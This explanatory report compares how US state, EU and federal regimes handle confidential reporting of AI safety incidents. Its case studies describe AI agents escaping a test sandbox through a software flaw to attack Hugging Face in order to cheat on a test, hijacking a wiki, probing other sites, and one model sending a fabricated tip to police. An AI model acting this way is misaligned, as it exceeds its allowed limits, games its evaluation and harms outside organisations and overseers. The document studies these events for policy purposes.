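# Confidential Reporting of AI Safety Signals to Regulators

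## What a confidential safety report is and who has to file one

In confidential reporting of AI safety signals, a company that develops advanced AI models tells a public authority about evidence that a model or its safeguards may be dangerous, without publishing that evidence at the same time. Developers train and test their models for months before anyone else can use them, so they are usually the first to see such evidence and sometimes the only ones. Aviation and medicine have had confidential reporting schemes for decades, but the practice is new in AI. California's legal duty to report began on 1 January 2026, New York's begins a year later, and US federal agencies published their guidance in October 2026. The disputes are mostly about how much a company should have to report and who gets to see it.

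### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, during an internal OpenAI test of how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. OpenAI says they targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

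It is only partly clear what OpenAI knew and when. The company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI then published an account, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

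California's new reporting law played no part in this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports under the law, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". So the public learned about the attack from Hugging Face's notice, from OpenAI, and from a late-August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations given access by OpenAI. The investigation described some 1,200 AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) finding a shared message board and about 700 of them joining the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, starting on 26 June, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the failure, as Mission Local reported.

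If the attack had met the threshold, OpenAI would have had to send Cal OES a short filing with the date, the reasons the event qualified, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The public would have had no right to a copy. Without a filing, the state had to seek the information itself. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then issued a subpoena. In November he sued the company.

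### The terms

People use "incident" loosely in this field, and each law has its own definition of a reportable one. In this report, a *safety signal* is information suggesting that a model or its safeguards may be dangerous, whether or not harm has occurred. The irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May was a safety signal. A laboratory test in which a model gave useful help with a biological weapon would also be one.

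An *incident* is an event in which a model caused harm or crossed a boundary that people had set for it. By this definition, the OpenAI models caused an incident when they left the sandbox, before they touched Hugging Face. A *near miss* is an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have. If a monitor had cut the models off after they found the flaw in the library service but before they got through it, that would have been a near miss, and engineers could arguably have learned as much from it as from the escape itself. Incidents and near misses both produce safety signals, but many signals come from tests and internal risk assessments without either having occurred, so a reporting duty triggered only by an incident would miss them.

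A *confidential report* is a report to a public authority that the public cannot obtain on request. It need not be anonymous, and the authority normally knows which company filed it. Confidentiality does not stop the company from publishing the same facts itself. Confidential reporting also differs from whistleblowing, in which an employee bypasses the employer and goes to the authorities. California law protects both routes, and Cal OES also accepts incident reports from members of the public.

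California's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to set up one mechanism for reporting incidents and another through which large developers can "confidentially submit" summaries of their risk assessments. That passage applies "confidentially" only to the summaries, but the state's reporting portal, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offers confidential submission for both incident reports and summaries, and the law exempts both from public-records requests.

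### Four audiences

A developer with a safety signal in hand has four possible audiences, and each needs something different from it.

The regulator needs enough information to judge whether the danger is continuing and whether other companies are likely to face it. Some of the bodies that receive these reports are not regulators in the full sense. Cal OES is an emergency-management office, and the Attorney General brings cases against developers that break the law. The European AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, can do more with the same report. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

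Affected parties are the people and organisations outside the developer whose systems, data or interests the model touched. Hugging Face needed to know which of its credentials the models had stolen, and a report to California officials would not have told it. OpenAI said in the autumn that it had notified affected organisations, but Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion on its own first. Older laws in all 50 US states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data, as CNA explained in September 2026. Those laws may not cover a break-in by an AI agent that exposes no personal data.

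Other developers can use technical detail most directly. A company that runs the same library service in its own sandbox has the same vulnerability until someone warns it. Commercial rivalry and fear of liability both discourage such warnings.

KQED noted that telling the state about an incident "is not the same as reporting the incident to the public", and no US law imposes a general duty to tell the public. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, according to CNA. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it to anyone if there is no breach and no effect on investors or consumers.

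NIST (the US standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. The guidance has separate steps for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public, but no separate step for other developers.

### The regimes in December 2026

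Under these laws, who must report depends mostly on how much computing power went into training a model. This is counted in operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and the largest training runs take more than 10^26 of them (a one followed by 26 zeros). Some duties also depend on revenue.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Who receives reports | In force | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
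| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: those who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers: the same, with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Cal OES | Since 1 January 2026 | Binding |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, on terms close to California's | State of New York | From 1 January 2027 | Binding from that date |
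| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, in a framework that California's inspired | State of Illinois | Passed in 2026 | Binding law |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Companies that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver; no revenue test | European AI Office | Code: since August 2025. Commission's enforcement powers: since 2 August 2026 | Act binding; signing the Code voluntary |
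| US federal guidance | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents; no computing or revenue threshold | Centres at NIST and the NSA | Published 16 October 2026 | Voluntary |

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, the law's term for reportable events, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. News accounts often describe SB 53 as a law for these companies alone (CalMatters, 2025). The fines of up to $1 million per violation do apply only to large frontier developers, according to the clause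 quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A small company that trains a very large model and does not report an incident would therefore break the law but not face that fine.

It is hard to know whether anyone has filed an incident report, partly because the law does not let outsiders request the filings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". It may also be that few events have qualified. Critical safety incidents are, roughly, events that involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its developer, and Bauer-Kahan said that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed.

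New York and Illinois built on California's model. Kodama and Chen found New York's RAISE Act so similar to California's SB 53 that they noted only its shorter deadline (72 hours) and more detailed safety frameworks. Illinois added a requirement for third-party safety auditors, which California had dropped. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) described the requirement as the first in the country. With an auditor inside the company, the developer is no longer the only party that knows what there was to report in confidence.

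The European threshold is ten times lower than California's, so it covers more companies. The Act binds all of them. The Code of Practice explains in detail how to comply, and a company may decline to sign it, as Meta did, if it can show another adequate means of compliance. The European duty may be narrower in one respect, because California's law applies once a developer begins a large enough training run, whereas the EU definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI said that the models behind the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Under the EU definition, a developer could at least argue that the Act did not cover an incident caused by the unreleased model alone.

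The AI Office can demand information that developers have not volunteered. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, it sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about the safety, security and monitoring of models, and a company that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover. Unlike a reporting duty, this power requires the office to know what to ask about, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known to ask about the warning signs there in May.

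The US federal government invites developers to report AI safety incidents but does not require them to. The October guidance covers what the agencies call a control incident, a significant action by an AI agent that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed and that compromises the operator's limits or human oversight. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company, so the definition includes escapes that stay inside a developer's own network. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies encourage developers to share information about control incidents and near misses with two centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. Developers must still report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where existing law requires it. The voluntary federal scheme covers a wider range of events than California's mandatory one.

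These federal documents use "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explained that SI in the order includes the existing statutory definition of AI, and that statutes keep their old wording until Congress amends them. The NIST centre is therefore called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the guidance uses the term "SI control incident". The new name does not imply that these systems are superintelligent in the older sense of far exceeding human ability in nearly everything.

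### How the duty grew

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first US reporting duty for frontier models. It required companies training models above 10^26 operations to report their training runs and safety test results to the federal government. The order focused more on models in general than on incidents, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener had meanwhile proposed a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Researchers were by then sketching schemes built around incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed that developers set out, before release, a reasoned case that a system does not threaten national security, and then notify a government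 agency within 24 hours of any event that weakened a claim in that case. This would cover a very wide range of events, since an event can weaken a claim without hurting anybody. SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which Newsom signed in 2025, covers a much narrower range. New York passed the RAISE Act the same year, and Illinois followed in 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks, and describe its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy.

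The events of summer 2026 have prompted proposals to broaden the narrow version. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' recommendations, delivered on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported, cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Making these legal duties would require new legislation, which California's lawmakers could introduce from 7 December. In Congress, a bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

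## Arguments for and against telling the regulator first

Under the California, New York, Illinois and EU laws, developers send incident reports to a public authority rather than to the public. This needs some justification, since most people a dangerous model could harm are outside government. Supporters of a confidential first stage argue that developers will write more candidly, that dangerous technical details will stay contained, that the regulator can warn others before attackers learn of a weakness, and that it can compare reports from different companies, which no single company could do. These arguments rest on different assumptions, some weaker than others.

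### An early proposal

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early version of the case in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer. The paper proposed "differential disclosure", in which different recipients get different detail. Only government would learn about a model's architecture, training data and computing power, and the developer's plans for future training runs. Other developers and independent experts, as well as government, would receive test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards. An incident report would therefore describe the hazardous use of the model but leave out how the company had trained it.

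The same idea can apply inside government, so that a finding about biological weapons might go to a biosecurity agency and no other agency. Under the proposal, only developers that contribute reports would receive other developers' reports, which prevents free-riding. Copies sent to competitors and outside experts could omit the filing company's name, while government would normally see it. The proposal does not include the general public among the recipients.

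Kolt and colleagues' appendix on cybersecurity shows how hard it would be to sort information between government and the wider group. Government alone would get a list of known vulnerabilities in the software a developer uses to build its models, while the wider group would get a description of any incident in which a model discovered a new software vulnerability. The flaw in OpenAI's library service, which its models used to reach Hugging Face, would arguably fit both categories. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged the overlap and left the precise boundary open.

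### The case for confidentiality

A developer decides how much to put in a report, and a full account can hurt the company. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously. A company has less to lose by being candid if only a regulator reads the report. Aviation's confidential scheme relies on the same assumption.

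But developers have reason to fear the regulator as well as the public, because the European AI Office can fine them. Confidentiality doesn't protect them from fines, so Kolt and colleagues also wanted a safe harbour (a rule that shields those who report from some legal liability). The EU's Code of Practice offers part of this protection. Its signatories recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, reads this as an attempt to stop companies from arguing that doubtful events fall below the reporting threshold. The law firm act legal, in its guide *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is less sure that the principle will hold in practice.

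Confidentiality may do more to speed up reporting than to make it candid, since a company will presumably send unfinished findings to an official sooner than it will publish them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation.

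The European evidence on candour is mixed. On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*; The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). Hennis doubts that the law required the report. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, counted the wiki among the events that OpenAI had not reported. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although the spokesperson's on-the-record statement makes a filing more likely. Euractiv's account is better supported in another case, in which outside researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw there. The Commission confirmed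 that OpenAI had sent no formal report, even though a confidential channel was open. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

The containment argument depends on a report containing something an attacker could use and could not easily get elsewhere. That is plausible for biology. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report whether a model can identify the most hazardous and accessible biological agents, or suggest ways to enhance them, and an attacker could learn from published results which model to ask. The argument is much weaker for some of the summer's hacking incidents. Anthropic's models got into three organisations through weak passwords and services that required no login, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, so there was little secret technique to protect.

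Early warning works only if others share the weakness and the regulator can identify and reach them before attackers do. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that shared weaknesses are fairly common in software and argue that government should have the power to alert vulnerable companies. Telling the regulator first can give defenders a few days to fix the flaw, whereas publishing first alerts them and attackers at the same time.

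Developers could also warn each other without going through a regulator. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange such information. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the members were using the agreement. A hospital or bank that runs the same vulnerable software would also not receive warnings exchanged only among AI companies.

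Comparing companies requires several developers to report similar things in a similar form. Hoefer argues that one odd event is easy to dismiss, while many reports together can show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm. The July incidents are a small example. OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown software flaw and Anthropic's through a misconfigured test environment, but a reader of both accounts would notice that both companies had wrongly believed their tests were cut off from the internet.

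Anyone could make that comparison once both companies had published, so it does not strictly require confidentiality. But confidential reports could include events that companies would never publish. Kolt and colleagues observed that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 2,000 reports, covered tangible harms from deployed systems but did not track near misses or vulnerabilities.

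### The case against

A regulator may be unable to act on what it learns. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They write that American states often lack the expertise and resources for national security questions, and that some state laws restrict an agency from passing on what it learns from developers' assessments of their internal use of models. The European AI Office is better placed, but not large. It had more than 140 staff in 2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology said the Commission planned to add capacity for evaluating models, especially in cybersecurity, and hoped to have it working by 2027 (Virkkunen,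 *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

Kolt and colleagues anticipated this objection and set four conditions for a government recipient: it must keep information secure, understand it, have the authority and resources to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. They also said governments would have to develop this combination over time. The objection therefore applies mostly to the choice of recipient. A weak agency can pass reports to a stronger one if the law allows it, as Arnold and Llerena want states to do. If the agency cannot pass them on, early warning and comparison are no longer reasons to tell the regulator first, and publication at least lets other people do the agency's work.

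Critics also say that secrecy protects companies' reputations. Kolt and colleagues proposed removing company names partly for this purpose, so that a damaging report would not tarnish the company that filed it. But they also expected outside scrutiny to push less cautious companies into spending more on safety, and concern for its reputation is one of the few pressures on a developer to be careful. Customers cannot hold a failure against a company if they never hear of it, as happened with US medical-device reports that doctors could not see.

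How serious this objection is depends on what would have happened without the confidential report. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In that case, the alternative to a confidential report was telling no one. A regulator that knows about an event can at least press the company to disclose it, but this answers the objection only if the company does not decide when the secrecy ends.

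The need for outside experts is a harder objection to answer. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, academics, policy specialists, sceptics and employees of rival companies were asking useful questions in public. Arnold and Llerena credit the researcher Stephen Casper with several of them, such as how hard the sandbox had been to escape and whether the models' instructions had pushed them towards cheating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study. The Next Web noted that outside researchers had found the German wiki when neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had.

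Regulators can include some of these people in confidential discussions. The EU has a scientific panel of independent experts, mostly academics, who have each signed a declaration of confidentiality. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. But a panel includes only the people somebody thought to appoint, and members cannot raise their doubts with colleagues elsewhere. The EU panel also met ten weeks after the Commission said the companies had briefed it. The objection still partly holds, and it is a strong reason to publish eventually.

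The last worry is theft, since an archive of every leading developer's weaknesses would attract spies and criminals. Kolt and colleagues list interception by malicious actors among the main obstacles to their own proposal. They would require recipients to have strong security and would send different material to different agencies, which would limit what one break-in could expose. Regulators can also ask for less detail, because an agency can judge whether a danger is continuing without holding working attack code. The developer already keeps the same detail on its own network, so a report adds a second place to steal it from, a real risk but probably a modest one if the report is short.

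### The Commission's advance notice in July 2026

On Friday 31 July, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their hacking incidents before the public knew. One official said they were in contact with both companies, expected more information, and would see whether to "follow up more formally". The Indian Express reported the remarks, which are the best evidence so far of what happens when developers tell a regulator first.

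The officials did not say when the companies had briefed them, but the dates suggest that the briefings came days rather than weeks before the public disclosures. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could tell the Commission early only that its own models were responsible. Anthropic apparently began reviewing more than 140,000 of its test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure, Hardwareluxx reported. If so, it found its three cases after 21 July and published them on 30 July, so the Commission could have known about them at most nine days before the public.

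It is not publicly known what the Commission did in those days. The officials did not mention warning other developers, or testing or restricting the models. A regulator can warn companies privately, so the Commission may still have acted. It also had few powers at the time, because its enforcement powers began two days after the officials spoke. If it did not act, that is therefore weak evidence of what a regulator with full powers would do.

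The formal follow-up came later. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the AI Office did not name the recipients of its August requests for information, and that Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent both companies requests. Constantin had not independently verified the report. Virkkunen said the first requests included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Hardwareluxx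 reported that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. It also reported that experts consider the Act inapplicable to these incidents because the Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission representative disagreed, saying the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

So the two companies were willing to brief a regulator early, at least about events they were about to publish. This weakly supports the argument about candour, but the documents were reportedly inadequate, which counts against it. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies have also briefed the Commission about incidents that never became public, which would be more revealing. There is no evidence that the advance notice protected anyone. The one documented benefit to another developer, Anthropic's discovery of its own intrusions,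 seems to have followed from OpenAI's public announcement.

### Three designs compared

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among the seven choices in designing a reporting system. This order makes sense because the three obvious designs have different strengths.

| | Confidential only | Public only | Confidential first, public later |
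|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Highest, if the regulator does not punish honest reports | Lowest, because plaintiffs and rivals read every word | High, if the original report stays closed and the regulator publishes a summary |
| Dangerous detail | Stays contained unless someone steals it | Either reaches attackers or never enters the report | Stays contained until the company fixes the weakness |
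| Warning others | Depends entirely on the regulator | Everyone hears at once, including attackers | Regulator can warn first, and the public notice reaches anyone it missed |
| Comparing companies | Only the regulator can do it | Anyone can, using what companies choose to publish | The regulator compares full reports, outsiders compare summaries |
| Outside scrutiny | Only from experts whom the regulator appoints | Immediate | Delayed |

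California comes closest to the confidential-only design, although developers there may still publish their own accounts. Google's handling of the Gemini hacks shows how a public-only system works when no law sets a deadline. The events of July resembled the staged design, but only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to act in that order.

The staged design fits the arguments above best, partly because they justify secrecy for such different periods. Early warning justifies it only until the problem is fixed, which may take days. Containment can justify withholding the hazardous part of a biological finding indefinitely, but not the rest. Candour justifies keeping engineers' own accounts of their mistakes confidential for a long time, but not hiding that an event took place. Comparison across companies requires a common store of reports but hardly any secrecy.

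It can also fail in two ways. If the developer or the regulator can postpone publication without limit, it becomes the confidential-only design. If developers know that their full text will be published in a few months, they will write it with press coverage in mind from the start. A publication date fixed by law deals with the first problem, and a separate public summary deals with much of the second. How long the confidential stage should last depends on what the recipient can do in the meantime. Cal OES can do much less with a report than the European AI Office can, so the case for a long confidential stage is weaker in California than in the EU.

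## Deciding which events must be reported

Whether to tell the regulator before the public matters only for events that a developer has to report. Which events those are depends on the *trigger*, the legal condition that makes a report due. The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the trigger's wording can matter. California officials say the event fell outside their law, but two authors writing in Lawfare, a legal publication, think it fell under the European one. It plainly fits the voluntary definition that US federal agencies published three months later.

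### The definition in California, New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena found that the three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changing or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
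- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies them can run the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in a particular way. It might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder,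 assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly uses the same casualty and damage figures.

So outside the deception category, an event is reportable only once someone is hurt or the damage is enormous. If a spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until it led to an injury. It also would not have to report a model that escaped and was recaptured without causing harm, unless the model deceived the developer in the process. SB 53 requires faster reporting when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer that foresees a death may therefore not have to report anything under SB 53 until the death happens.

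This fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports would help government respond if advanced capabilities emerged that might threaten the public, which is a reason to collect reports of warning signs as well as injuries.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the words "death or bodily injury" in the weights and loss-of-control categories to late amendments. Lawmakers also loosened the definition of catastrophe at some point. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the final law counts serious injuries as well as deaths and sets the number at 50. This change makes little practical difference to reporting, since an event near either number would be on the news.

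New York also started with a broader definition. In the bill that Willkie (2025) described, a "safety incident" included an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it brought several key definitions closer to California's. A company that operates in both states now has one definition to learn, which is convenient, but New York's earlier definition would have given better warning of harm.

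New York kept a useful difference from California in when the duty to report begins. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a New York developer's duty can begin when it learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. In California, the duty begins when the developer discovers the incident. A New York developer will therefore have less room to wait for certainty, although the suspected event must be just as severe.

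### The EU's serious incident

The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results, but its list is wider. In a commentary on the European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems, Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a malfunction counts only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. Article 3 of the Act lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

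The Code of Practice gives more detail on reportable events for the most capable general-purpose models. The guide by act legal lists a "serious cybersecurity breach" among these events, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. If a spy copied a model's weights, the theft would therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California. For deaths and infrastructure failures, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to trigger a report.

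Under the Code, a developer reporting a serious incident should include any connected patterns it has noticed, which may include data on near misses. The Code does not require developers to report a near miss that is not connected to a serious incident.

The European approach also assumes that someone can trace a harm to a system. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance for high-risk systems is written for a single AI system failing on a single occasion. Their examples are the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes, and pricing algorithms in the German fuel market that raised prices without explicit coordination. In such cases, each company could truthfully report that its own system had worked as designed. The Hugging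 Face attack involved hundreds of agents, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so it was at least clear who would have to file a report. That duty would be much harder to assign if the agents belonged to several companies.

### The federal control incident and near miss

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA instead defined the event by what the AI agent did. In a *control incident*, an agent takes significant actions that it wasn't instructed to take, and these compromise limits that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. Such an incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use.

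The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from the older legal idea of a cybersecurity incident, in which an information system is the target. The two overlap when an agent hacks another company, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, moving physical machinery, and contacting outsiders without permission.

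Anthropic has said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. If nobody told the model to send the tip, this looks like a control incident. But it would be very hard to fit into California's law, because the tip apparently injured nobody and the model deceived the police rather than its developer.

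The word "uninstructed" is the most disputed part of the definition. According to National Law Review, the agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads) or from a backdoor planted in the model. In TechRadar, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. He has a good case from a victim's point of view, since the damage is the same whoever gave the instruction. The exclusion makes more sense if the aim is to learn when models depart from their instructions on their own. But whether an action was instructed is a poor test for deciding whether to file an early report, because a developer may need weeks to work out whether a hidden instruction caused an agent's behaviour.

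The break-ins by Anthropic's models are another hard case. The same article says the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, while Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline simulation. The models had been set to hack, so in one sense they followed instructions. But they had presumably not been set to hack real companies, and the break-ins probably fall under the federal definition because it includes the word "implicit".

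The agencies also leave "significant" undefined. They advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. That is reasonable in voluntary guidance, but a law with the same wording would let each company decide which events are severe enough to report to the government.

The federal definition of a near miss requires a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. The agencies value near misses because they can reveal gaps in controls before those gaps cause an incident.

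Although these definitions are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence parties demand in litigation. The definitions may also change, because NIST is considering a two-part revision of its general incident-response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and the other harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

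### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

Only a few facts about the breach matter for the definitions. Apparently nobody had told the models to leave their test environment or break into an outside company. The breach injured nobody, and the known financial harm was limited. At least one of the models was unreleased.

| Definition | What the breach had | What was missing or doubtful | Reportable? |
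|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: access to or theft of weights | No known theft of OpenAI's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| State laws: harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack | Harm on a catastrophic scale | No |
| State laws: loss of control | Models outside their intended limits | Death or bodily injury | No |
| State laws: deception of the developer | Models that got round restrictions in order to cheat on a test | Whether this was deception, and whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |
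| New York's 2025 bill, since replaced | An incident that arguably showed an increased risk of critical harm | How much evidence counts as "demonstrable" | Probably |
| EU AI Act: the four outcomes | Some harm to a company's systems | Whether the harm was serious enough | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | A cyberattack on an outside company | Whether the Act's exemption for testing applied | Probably |
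| Federal control incident | Significant uninstructed actions that broke the operator's limits | Nothing obvious | Yes, but voluntarily |
| Federal near miss | A foreseeable risk of a control incident | The incident actually happened, so this category no longer applies | No |

The table helps explain how California officials could conclude that the breach fell below their threshold. Without an injury or a catastrophe, the breach could qualify only under the deception category, and it would have had to meet every part of that category. Senator Wiener blames the law rather than the officials, and thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier and stronger SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

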